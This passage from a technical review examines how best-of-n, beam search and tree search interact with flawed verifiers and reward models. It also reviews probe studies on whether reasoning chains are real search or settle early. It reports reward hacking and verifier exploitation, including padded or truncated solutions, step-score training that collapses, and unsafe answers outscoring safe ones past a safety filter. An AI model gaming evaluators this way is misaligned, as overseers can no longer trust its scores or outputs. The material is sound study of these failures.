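Aouad and colleagues tested how peak reward depends on dataset size M by raising M from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They raised M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets mainly gave the evaluator a wider range of prompts. For the smallest evaluator, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two apart.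 The square root fit better for larger evaluators. Under either formula, each further gain requires a much larger dataset than the last.

### When true reward peaks and then falls

Gao and colleagues found their curve by experiment. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove when such a peak has to appear. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. The rate at which expected true reward changes with n is

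∫₀¹ r′(u) uⁿ (−ln u) du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, with the greatest weight near rank 1 − 1/n. With four samples, the result depends mostly on how true reward changes in the upper part of the ranking, and with 64, mostly on how it changes in the top few per cent. If true reward rises with the evaluator's score over most of the range but falls near the top, best-of-n will first improve and then get worse as n grows.

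Khalaf and colleagues' theorem says that expected true reward follows one of four patterns as n grows. It only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, depending on the slopes of r at the two ends of the ranking. The theorem assumes true reward is bounded, and it covers best-of-n and related methods that put steadily more weight on high-scoring answers.

| Pattern | True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Effect of a larger n |
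|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Better throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Better, then worse |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Worse, then better |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Worse from the start |

In the reward hacking pattern, the hacking threshold is the number of samples, n, beyond which true reward falls while the evaluator's score and the divergence keep rising. In the example with 1% exploits, the threshold is nine samples.

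The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose true reward is 0 for the bottom 90% of answers, 1 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 0 again to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. This reward is bounded, yet best-of-n earns about 0.10 with one sample, 0.95 with 50, 0.06 with 5,000 and almost 1 with a million, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if r changes direction at most once. That is a reasonable description of an evaluator that is sound on ordinary answers and fails on extreme ones, but someone has to check it for each evaluator. True reward may recover after declining from a peak, or collapse after improving steadily up to n = 100.

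Finding the threshold also requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues' method estimates it from a sample of answers that have both evaluator scores and true scores. They also studied a softer selection rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. In a test where the evaluator was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, this rule, when well tuned, earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. In some experiments with trained evaluators, higher scores went with lower true reward throughout, and the best policy was not to select by score at all.

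### Selection behind a safety filter

One remedy is to remove the exploits before ranking the answers. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) examined a system in which a learned filter rejects answers that look unsafe and a separate evaluator chooses among the rest. Some unsafe answers will get past the filter. How likely the evaluator is to choose one as n grows depends on how often unsafe answers receive very high scores compared with safe ones.

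Their main theorem compares how many answers from each of the two groups score above a cutoff that can rise with n. If the expected number of safe answers above the cutoff shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches certainty. For example, if 1% of all samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the chance is at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. This can happen however small the filter's average error is. If such answers make up a share ε of the samples, somewhat more than 1/ε samples will probably include one.

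Wachi and colleagues tested the mechanism on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. With one evaluator, the share of selected answers that were unsafe despite passing the filter rose from 9.1% for a single sample to 13.4% for 256. With another evaluator and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. In both cases, 1.6 percentage points came from prompts where every answer that passed the filter was unsafe. The rest came from unsafe answers that outscored safe ones, so the difference was due to the ranking. An automated classifier labeled the unsafe answers, so these rates include its mistakes.

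Limiting how far selection can move away from the filtered answers caps the risk at a level that does not grow with n. The limit does not remove the unsafe answers, and with the second evaluator it led to more unsafe selections (8.7%) than taking the top-scoring answer did (6.8%). A filter helps only to the extent that it removes answers the evaluator would overrate.

### Which assumptions fail for a chain of thought

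All the best-of-n results assume independent samples, but in a chain of thought the model writes each new option after reading the earlier ones. It may copy them, as Gu and colleagues saw, which leaves fewer distinct options and would weaken both the gains from search and the danger of exploits. But a model can also build on a promising idea. Independent sampling might need a million attempts to produce an exploit made of five unlikely steps, whereas a model that recognises progress after each step could find it in a few dozen. Wachi and colleagues exclude such adaptive search from their theorems and suggest that it could amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does.

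The theory also treats the evaluator as fixed and separate from the model. In self-verification, the model evaluates its own answers, and may make the same errors in evaluating them as it made in writing them. Its judgement may also change as it reasons, because an argument it wrote for one option is part of the text it reads when it compares that option with others.

A chain of thought also doesn't have to end with the highest-scoring option. The model might stop at the first option that seems good enough, which would limit how far it searches into the extremes of the ranking. Or it might weigh several lines of reasoning together, which is closer to the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search. The board-cutting experiments showed that such differences can change which search does better.

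One of the assumptions fails in a way that favours deeper reasoning. In best-of-n, the evaluator scores each answer once and gets no further information about it. But a reasoning model can substitute a number into its formula to check it, and a coding agent can run its program. Like checkmates in a chess tree, these checks replace an estimate with a fact, and a longer search can include more of them. The fact may still be the wrong one to rely on, as in the failing-tests example.

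Training can also change how common exploits are. The worked example fixed them at 1% of samples, but reinforcement learning makes whatever earned reward more frequent, including any undetected exploits. And no formula converts reasoning tokens into a number of independent samples. Ten thousand extra tokens might contain fifty new options, or one option checked fifty times. If the evaluator has exploitable errors, the best-of-n curves predict a greater risk of selecting an exploit in the first case and no added risk in the second.

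## Experiments with sampling and tree search guided by learned verifiers

Researchers can test how search depth interacts with a flawed evaluator by building the search outside the model. An ordinary language model, the generator, generates solutions or single steps. A separately trained verifier scores them, and a short program selects which to keep. Researchers can then deepen the search without changing the verifier, which is much harder to do inside a chain of thought.

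### How verifiers learn to score

An outcome verifier reads a complete solution and estimates the probability p that its final answer is correct. To train one, researchers let the generator attempt many problems with known answers, and a program labels each attempt y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. Training then minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is 2.30 when the verifier gives a wrong solution a score of 0.9, but only 0.69 when it gives a score of 0.5, so training discourages confident mistakes. However, a solution in which two errors cancel still gets the label 1.

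A step verifier, also called a process reward model, scores each step in light of the problem and the steps before it. Its labels record either whether a step is correct or the step's value, which is how often the generator reaches the right answer from there. For example, rewriting x as x + 0 is correct but makes no progress toward the solution.

Lightman and co-authors made an influential case for step verifiers in 2023, using human labels. They had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each high-school competition problem in the MATH dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that choosing the best solution with a step verifier gave 78.2% accuracy, compared with 72.4% with an outcome verifier.

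The founding study of search with such verifiers is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024). They first trained a step verifier on the labels released by Lightman's team, and found that it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n sampling. They suspected that the labels did not carry over to their own generator, Google's PaLM 2, because the labels described GPT-4's solutions.

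Snell and colleagues therefore made value labels without annotators. For each training question, the generator sampled 16 solutions, then 16 continuations from every step of each solution. If 12 of the 16 continuations reached the right answer, the step was labeled 0.75. A verifier trained on these labels beat an outcome verifier at best-of-n, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They used only its score for the last step, so training on step labels seems to have made it better at scoring whole solutions.

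### From best-of-n to tree search

Snell and colleagues used a weighted form of best-of-n, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose two solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and one ends in 15, with a score of 0.7. Ordinary best-of-n returns 15, but the weighted form returns 12 because its scores add up to 0.9.

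Beam search uses the verifier to score partial solutions. With 16 beams and a width of 4, the generator writes 16 first steps and the program keeps the four that score highest. The generator then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and this repeats for up to 40 rounds. Beam search saves computation on bad starts, but it also discards any good solution whose early steps score low.

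Lookahead search changes how beam search scores a step. The generator first continues the solution for k more steps, choosing its most probable token each time. The verifier's score at the end of that continuation then becomes the step's score, much as a chess program looks further ahead before estimating a position. Each beam requires k + 1 times as many generations, so a limit of 256 generations allows only 64 beams when k = 3.

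When Monte Carlo tree search is applied to text, the branches are partial solutions instead of moves in a game. In each round, the program walks down from the question, adds and scores a new step, and updates the averages along the path. At each fork, a common version takes the branch with the highest value of

average score + c √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 0.5, branch A averages 0.6 over ten visits, and branch B averages 0.5 over two. A scores 0.85 and B scores 1.06, so the search tries B next even though its average is lower.

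Snell and colleagues did not run this full procedure. They argued that its exploration mainly helps to train the estimates, and that lookahead search represents the procedure well once a verifier is trained and frozen. That simplification is reasonable, but it could matter when the verifier is wrong, because the full procedure can return to a branch that scored badly at first, while beam and lookahead search discard it permanently.

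### When deeper search helped

Snell and colleagues ran these methods on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 generations. To measure difficulty, they had the generator attempt each problem 2,048 times, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate.

Averaged over all problems, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-n. On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search lost accuracy as its budget increased, while best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

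The decline on easy questions looks like the overoptimisation that theory predicts for a flawed evaluator. Snell and colleagues argue that the verifier already assesses most solutions to easy questions correctly, so stronger selection mostly amplifies irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder questions, the generator rarely finds the right answer without guidance, so guidance helps more than it harms.

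The solutions contained more direct signs of exploitation. The search selected some that ended in repetitive steps with almost no information, and others only one or two steps long, because the verifier scored them highly. Lookahead search, the deepest method, generally did worst at a given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to both the computation spent on the extra steps and exploitation of the verifier. Their comparison cannot separate the two, because lookahead search has fewer beams at the same budget. It shows that lookahead was a poor use of computation with this verifier, but not that looking further ahead made each choice worse.

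Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly outperformed best-of-n with up to four times less computation, for example with 16 generations instead of 64. This figure leaves out the computation needed to measure difficulty. A version that needed no answer key still averaged the verifier's scores over 2,048 samples per question, far more than the search saved. Much of that version's benefit also faded at higher budgets, while grouping questions by true success rates kept helping. The result shows how useful an accurate estimate of difficulty would be if it took little computation.

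Search also depends on what the generator can propose. Snell and colleagues gave their small model extra test-time compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly, keeping total computation equal. The small model often did better on easy and medium questions, but the larger one did better on the hardest, where the small model seldom produced anything worth selecting.

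A verifier's skill at spotting errors only roughly predicts how well it guides a search. Liu and colleagues tested six step verifiers with two generators, using best-of-n, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. One verifier, Skywork-PRM-7B, was middling at finding the first error in a written solution but came first in four of the six comparisons. This fits the theoretical result that average accuracy matters less than which solutions the verifier overrates.

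### How often to check

Beam search calls the verifier after every step, while best-of-n calls it only at the end. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a search that calls the verifier once every g steps, where g can be set anywhere between those two extremes.

Checking early can shorten a search. Someone guessing a three-letter word at random, with a perfect checker, needs an average of 78 tries (26 per letter) if the checker responds to each letter, but 26³, or 17,576, if it responds only to complete words. Real verifiers make mistakes and take time to run, which favors checking less often. If the search tries four continuations at each check, the generator produces four steps for every step of progress when g = 1, but two when g = 3, because it branches only once every three steps.

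With a strong mathematics model as the generator, Chen and colleagues got about 88% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by checking every third step. Checking every step took about four times the computation to reach 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model did best with a check at every step. Sparser checking may work partly because a "step" is just a line of text. More than half of the time, the verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps, so many checks gave the search almost no new information. On the harder AIME problems, sparser checking tended to do better for every generator once the budget was moderate or large.

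*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, by Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about large budgets, arguing that fine-grained checking works better when either the budget is large or the problem is hard. Its own results contradict the claim about large budgets. With 32 candidates on easy problems, best-of-n with an outcome verifier scored 89.7% and beam search with a step verifier scored 87.4%. The step verifier was ahead only on hard problems, by 63.1% to 55.4%. The proof is also unreliable, because it defines difficulty as the chance that a random attempt succeeds and then treats higher values as harder.

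Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they changed the interval between checks and kept the same verifier. Krasniqi and colleagues changed the verifier when they moved to finer checking, so either change could explain their results. Their finding that step-level guidance helps most on hard problems still holds, and it matches what Snell and colleagues had found.

### Learning to search without a verifier

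A developer could skip verifiers and train a model to imitate successful chains of thought, including their false starts and corrections. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with training or searching against a signal of correctness.

Their measure rewards speed as well as accuracy. A model with a budget of H tokens earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for every token left. With a budget of 1,000, solving the problem at token 400 earns 600 points. Imitation has trouble with this measure because successful examples vary in length. The model copies the slow ones along with the fast ones, and its training contains no signal about which steps were unnecessary.

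Setlur and colleagues prove that, with n training examples and a budget of H tokens, the shortfall from imitation grows in the worst case like H/√n, while the shortfall from a simple method that uses correctness labels grows at most like H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows like √H. With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, the shortfalls are on the order of 100 points for imitation and 1 point for the method that uses labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

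The theorem requires that the original model's solutions vary enough in reward and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing one better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that common pretrained models meet both conditions. In their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the gap widened with the token budget, as predicted. Best-of-n with a verifier also beat s1, a model trained by imitation, across a range of budgets.

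"Verification" here includes the 0-or-1 rewards used to train R1, so the theorem does not imply that a model needs a verifier when it answers. A reasoning model may carry in its parameters what it learned from those rewards.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step verifiers and tree search

In addition to citing unclear step boundaries and the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek objected that step verifiers need their own retraining pipeline, according to the R1 case study in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

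Snell and colleagues' experiments help explain that objection. Their value labels record how often one particular generator succeeds from a given step. When they fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its answers, the verifier they had trained on its ordinary solutions worked less well, and they had to train another. Reinforcement learning changes the generator thousands of times, so a verifier trained at the start estimates the success rate of an outdated version.

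Later attempts to train models on step scores led to the reward hacking that DeepSeek had feared. Liu and colleagues describe models that learned to pad their answers with correct but unnecessary steps, or to write hardly any steps. Snell and colleagues' search had produced the same two distortions without changing the generator's parameters. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, training on step scores alone collapsed. Other teams have had better results by combining step scores with a check of the final answer.

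DeepSeek wanted to use tree search in a self-improvement loop. Search would find better solutions than the model would write unaided, the model would learn from them, and the improved model would make the next search stronger. Game-playing programs have improved this way, but DeepSeek's loop stalled without a good enough estimator to guide the search. This result is compatible with Snell and colleagues' gains, which came from answering questions with a frozen generator and an already trained verifier.

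It also does not rule out tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on problems with checkable answers. Its search compares unfinished branches across the whole tree, whereas the usual method starts from the question and works down each time. Training on the wrong solutions the model was most confident in worked best, scoring 0.86 points higher on average across mathematics benchmarks than training on wrong solutions chosen at random. This evidence comes from one small model and may not carry over to a model of R1's size.

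*DeepSeek-R1* concluded that reinforcement learning could in principle master any task that a verifier can evaluate reliably, however hard the task is for people. It named writing as a task that has no such verifier. On this view, what a model can learn to do well depends on which verifiers are available.

### From mathematics to general-purpose evaluators

Early step verifiers often did worse on problems unlike those they were trained on. According to Liu and colleagues, those trained on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets become less accurate on AIME-level questions. One trained on mathematics did fairly well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history. Training it on a mixture of subjects, including law, philosophy and biology, improved its results in all of them. Verifiers can still be useful on problems harder than those they were trained on. In another study that Liu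 and colleagues cite, verifiers trained on easy problems improved accuracy on harder ones by 8 to 10% over a plain majority vote.

General reward models are trained on people's preferences between answers to all sorts of requests, so they can score almost any text, but their scores can be less reliable on text unlike their training data. One such model matched the human preference 72.3% of the time on familiar material, 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Another gave erratic scores to multiplications of very large numbers, which its training data probably did not include.

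A newer kind of evaluator writes a critique before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues call these evaluators generative reward models and compare them with verifiers that are built from the same language model but output only a number. The table gives the accuracy of the answers each kind selected from 32 candidates, on tests outside its training domain. Several figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues read them off published charts.

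| Test outside the training domain | Verifier that outputs only a number | Verifier that writes a critique |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| GPQA, graduate-level physics | 64% | 73% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 62% | 66% |

The written critique helped every time. The figures also depend on how good the 32 candidates were, so they are more useful for comparing the two kinds of verifier than for judging how good either one is.

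Some judges use a rubric, which is a written list of what counts as a good answer. For a request to plan a trip, the criteria might be that the traveller arrives before nine, stays within budget and has time to change trains. The judge scores each plan against these criteria. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a judge to write its own principles for each request. Rubric-ARM trains the rubric writer and the judge together from people's preferences, and EvoRubrics keeps updating the rubric writer as the model being graded improves.

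Rubrics let one evaluator handle requests that have no answer key. But if a travel-planning rubric leaves out the time needed to change trains, a deeper search may find a cheap itinerary with a two-minute connection. Liu and colleagues describe gains for rubric systems mostly on the kinds of task those systems were trained on, so there is less evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but in November 2025 it presented DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to verify the proofs it writes. This extends evaluation from final answers to whole arguments, but only in mathematics. Skill at finding gaps in a proof is weak evidence that a model can judge a travel plan.

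Evaluators may broaden as reasoning models improve. Liu and colleagues had a range of models solve problems and judge other solutions, and the better solvers were generally better judges. OpenAI's o3 judged 86.9% of mathematics solutions correctly, while Llama 3.1-8B managed 60.0%. GPT-4o was an exception, solving only 13.1% of the 2024 AIME problems but judging solutions better than a distilled version of R1 that solved 70%. For answers written by reasoning models such as R1, the model's own internal scores picked the right answer more often than outside step verifiers did, by at least 3.3%. This result doesn't show whether a model applies such scores while it is still reasoning.

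Even a broad evaluator may not rank answers consistently. Liu and colleagues note that a judge that compares two answers at a time can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. A search using this judge may return a different winner when the order of comparison changes, however many options it considers. In the August 2026 version of their survey, Liu and colleagues still regard generalisation to new domains as far from solved, especially for verifiers that output only a number.

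### From solutions to actions

Snell et al. and Chen et al. varied the search while keeping the generator and verifier fixed, so their results are good evidence about the effect of depth by itself. But they also fixed the goal, which was always to find the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so the tests could not show whether deeper search makes a model keep to one goal across different situations.

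A tree search can delete an unpromising line of algebra and go back after using only a few tokens, but an agent often cannot undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records. To search over irreversible actions, the agent has to predict their results or try them in a copy of the environment that it can reset.

Researchers have begun to build evaluators for this setting. AgentPRM scores each action by how much progress it makes toward the goal and how it relates to the agent's other actions. CSO looks for the step where a failed attempt went wrong, tries alternatives from that point, and trains the agent on those that succeed. Liu and colleagues also cite a reward model fine-tuned on agent tasks that improved search on tasks held out from its training. In all of these systems, the developers still define success, and the evaluator scores the agent's progress toward it.

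## Evidence on whether a long chain of thought is a search

In the puzzle CountDown, a player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, a player might search by trying (7 + 5) × 2, noticing that the 3 is left over, going back to the start and finding 7 × 3 + 5 − 2.

A reasoning model can write the same lines without searching. It may have settled on the answer before writing anything, and included the failed attempt because the chains of thought it learned from usually contain one. For the text to be a search, the model must still be able to reach different answers as it writes, its assessment of each must affect which one it keeps, and it must be able to return to one it set aside. The text alone can't show whether a model meets these conditions, so researchers also train small models to search, examine activations (the numbers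 a network computes as it processes each token), and cut or alter chains of thought to see whether the answer changes.

### What the traces look like

Xiang and colleagues argued that o1 and R1 perform search, partly from successful chains of thought for a single hard mathematics problem. o1's chain jumped between lines of argument, often returned to the same points and repeated derivations. R1's chain was smoother but included many steps that checked earlier ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved the problem, misjudged its solution, and worked out a new one from scratch.

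Xiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search on the same problem with an ordinary model, estimating the value of each partial solution from 128 attempts to complete it. They then wrote out every step of the search as one continuous text, and its jumps and repetitions resembled o1's. They hypothesize that o1's developers included written-out searches in its training data, but explicitly do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. R1 is less likely to have been trained on such searches, since DeepSeek abandoned tree search.

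A few successful traces on one problem show that models can write text that looks like backtracking, but not how often they do so or whether it affects the answer.

### Small models that learned to search

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, deliberately trained models to write out searches. They ran depth-first search on CountDown games with four numbers, following each branch to its end before backing up to the last fork and trying the next. A backtracking model with 17 million parameters was trained on these searches, dead ends included, while a direct model of the same kind was trained only on the correct solutions. They did the same with 38-million-parameter models for hard Sudoku boards, which start with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long chain. The direct model made many independent attempts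 and succeeded if any of them was right.

The direct model did better than the backtracking model on CountDown at equal computation, but worse on Sudoku. On CountDown, the backtracking model had learned its teacher's inefficiency, and it tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as depth-first search. Of the problems the direct model could solve, it solved most in fewer than ten attempts. Training the backtracking model on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but it still did worse than the direct model.

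Writing out every step also seems to have made the model less likely to do any of the work internally. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each written search, so that the model had to compute one step ahead without writing it down, it did about as well as the direct model. Long chains also take a lot of computation, because the model has to process all the earlier text to write each new token.

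Two differences probably help explain the result on Sudoku. A CountDown solution with four numbers takes only three operations, so a fresh attempt has a fair chance of getting them all right. A Sudoku solution needs about 60 correct entries, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would complete fewer than one board in twenty without revising. The search procedure that the models learned from was also more successful on Sudoku, where it solved 98% of the puzzles, than on CountDown, where it solved only 57% of the games.

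Qin and colleagues then applied the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The backtracking model improved at every computation budget and found new search strategies, while the direct model got better with a single attempt but worse with many. The backtracking model's improvement is the finding most relevant to reasoning models, because it shows that rewards can improve a search learned by imitation. Evaluation is easy in these puzzles, though, since checking whether a total equals 24 requires almost no judgement.

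### Changing an answer without words

A model may also be able to revise its answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers before producing each token. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can see what answer it would give after any pass. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions and recorded the probability of every option. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish", then "echinoderm".

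The model backtracked on 32% of the questions in their standard version. Cui and Ye counted the model as backtracking when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final answer.

They also report 34% higher accuracy on questions where the model backtracked than on those where it did not. This compares different questions, so it doesn't show that backtracking improved any answer. The 34% is probably a relative difference. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of backtracks, so a relative difference would mean about 39% accuracy on the other questions, while a difference of 34 percentage points would mean 18%, which is worse than guessing.

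Cui and Ye's third figure comes from an intervention. To make easy versions of the questions, they kept each question and its correct answer but replaced the plausible wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones. They counted exploration as finished once the probabilities had nearly stopped changing for three passes in a row. According to the abstract, exploration was 54% shorter on the easy versions. According to the body of the paper, the standard versions took 54% more steps than the easy ones, which would make exploration on the easy ones only about 35% shorter. When none of the four options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

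In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of one in four, but the three wrong answers account for every case they list, so the rate should be one in three. The observed 72% is still far higher. Further computation seems to override a quick association. But the question supplied all four options, so the model did not have to generate any, and gradually accumulating evidence for one answer could also change which option leads without a search. The experiment is good evidence that a model can revise its answer without words, but weaker evidence that it searches to do so.

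### Answers that settle early

An experimenter can find out when a reasoning model settles on an answer by cutting off its chain of thought after a sentence, marking the reasoning as finished, and making the model answer immediately. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer develops.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model's answer was the same throughout as the one it gave with no reasoning. When it had to choose a tool from a list, its choice almost never changed.

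Models tend to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, probes could often predict the final answer from the start, well before another language model could infer it from the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. Larger models in the R1 family also settled earlier on the same MMLU-Redux questions. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) observed early confidence in models that took shortcuts, so recall is not the only reason for it.

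Two of R1's chains illustrate the difference. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began and stayed high while the text went through all four options three times. On a question about printing an item in Python 3, the model first favoured an answer based on Python 2 syntax. The probe's prediction changed when the text turned to the difference between the versions.

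Backtracking and similar steps were less common when R1 already seemed confident, which suggests that they aren't only for show. In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those chains and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that. The timing was also inconsistent. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU-Redux, whereas gpt-oss-120b's inflection points tended to come before them.

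In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left out chains where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which made evidence of search more likely to appear. Even so, confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single step, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of that model's tokens, depending on the test, but after only 13 to 23% for a model from Google's Gemma 4 family. After the boundary, the models often kept hedging and re-checking, with almost no effect on the answer.

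To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on AIME problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer preserved, changes before the boundary | Answer preserved, changes after the boundary |
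|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven because the model still had the intact derivation in its context when the errors came later. Changing half of the later numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. So the model uses the later text, and errors there can change its answer, even if the unaltered text rarely does.

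Before the boundary, the chains look more like search. In many of them, gpt-oss-20b held one or more intermediate answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped them. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Repeated attempts at the same problem produced many of the same intermediate answers, with a median overlap between two attempts of 0.71 (shared answers divided by all distinct answers). Scalena and colleagues interpret these answers as hypotheses that the model considers and revises. Some may instead be subtotals, because a model forced to answer halfway through a calculation may give its latest result. Subtotals would also recur at similar points across attempts.

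Other interventions also suggest that much of the text has little influence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the internal probability of the correct answer in nine models, including several trained on R1's output. They compared it with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, and 58.0% of the mismatches were steps where the text continued after the probability had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. This is stronger evidence than their observation that the model's answer never changed during these steps, because they had selected the steps for showing almost no change. Their measure cannot detect when a model has settled on a wrong answer.

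Bogdan and co-authors, as summarised by Scalena and colleagues, blocked attention between steps so that the model could not use one step when writing another. They found that a few sentences had most of the influence on the final answer. Experimenters can also resample a chain, regenerating it many times from a chosen step to see how often the ending changes. Boppana and colleagues consider this an effective test of cause and effect, but one that takes too much computation to use thoroughly on large models with long chains.

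The evidence for search is weakest where a model chooses an action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a software tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could already score a random case that ended in a tool call higher than a random case that didn't, more than 90% of the time. Pushing the model's activations toward or away from a tool call reversed 11 to 79% of choices at the strongest settings, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. For example, when a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, the altered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

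With Qwen3-4B, the intervention reversed more choices when reasoning was on than when it was off. The opposite would be more likely if reasoning independently checked the initial choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the experiment does not show that the state before reasoning determines the choice. The request also often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, so there may be little to search for. There could be more to search for in a plan with many steps.

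The first premise of the argument from deeper search was that a model uses its extra reasoning to generate and compare options. The experiments support this for hard problems, mainly in the part of the chain before the answer settles. On easy questions and simple tool choices, much of the text comes after the model has in effect chosen. If a larger thinking budget mostly lengthens the text after that choice, it doesn't deepen the search.

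### Whether a model can tell that it is right

A search also needs an evaluator. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for one inside six open reasoning models, five of which were trained to imitate R1's output. They split each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and identified the intermediate answer in each part. They used a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the model's activations at the end of that part.

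The probe ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 84% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, and more than 90% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. It could also predict, less accurately, whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished working it out.

Probes worked much less well on an ordinary Llama model of the same size, which suggests that training on long chains strengthens the signal. The probe may instead be picking up the results of checks written out in the long chains. That would still be self-verification, but it would happen partly in the text.

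The models make only partial use of this signal. The 8-billion-parameter model often kept reasoning after its activations already indicated that it was right. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being correct, it used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for the full chains. At another setting, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% for similar token use.

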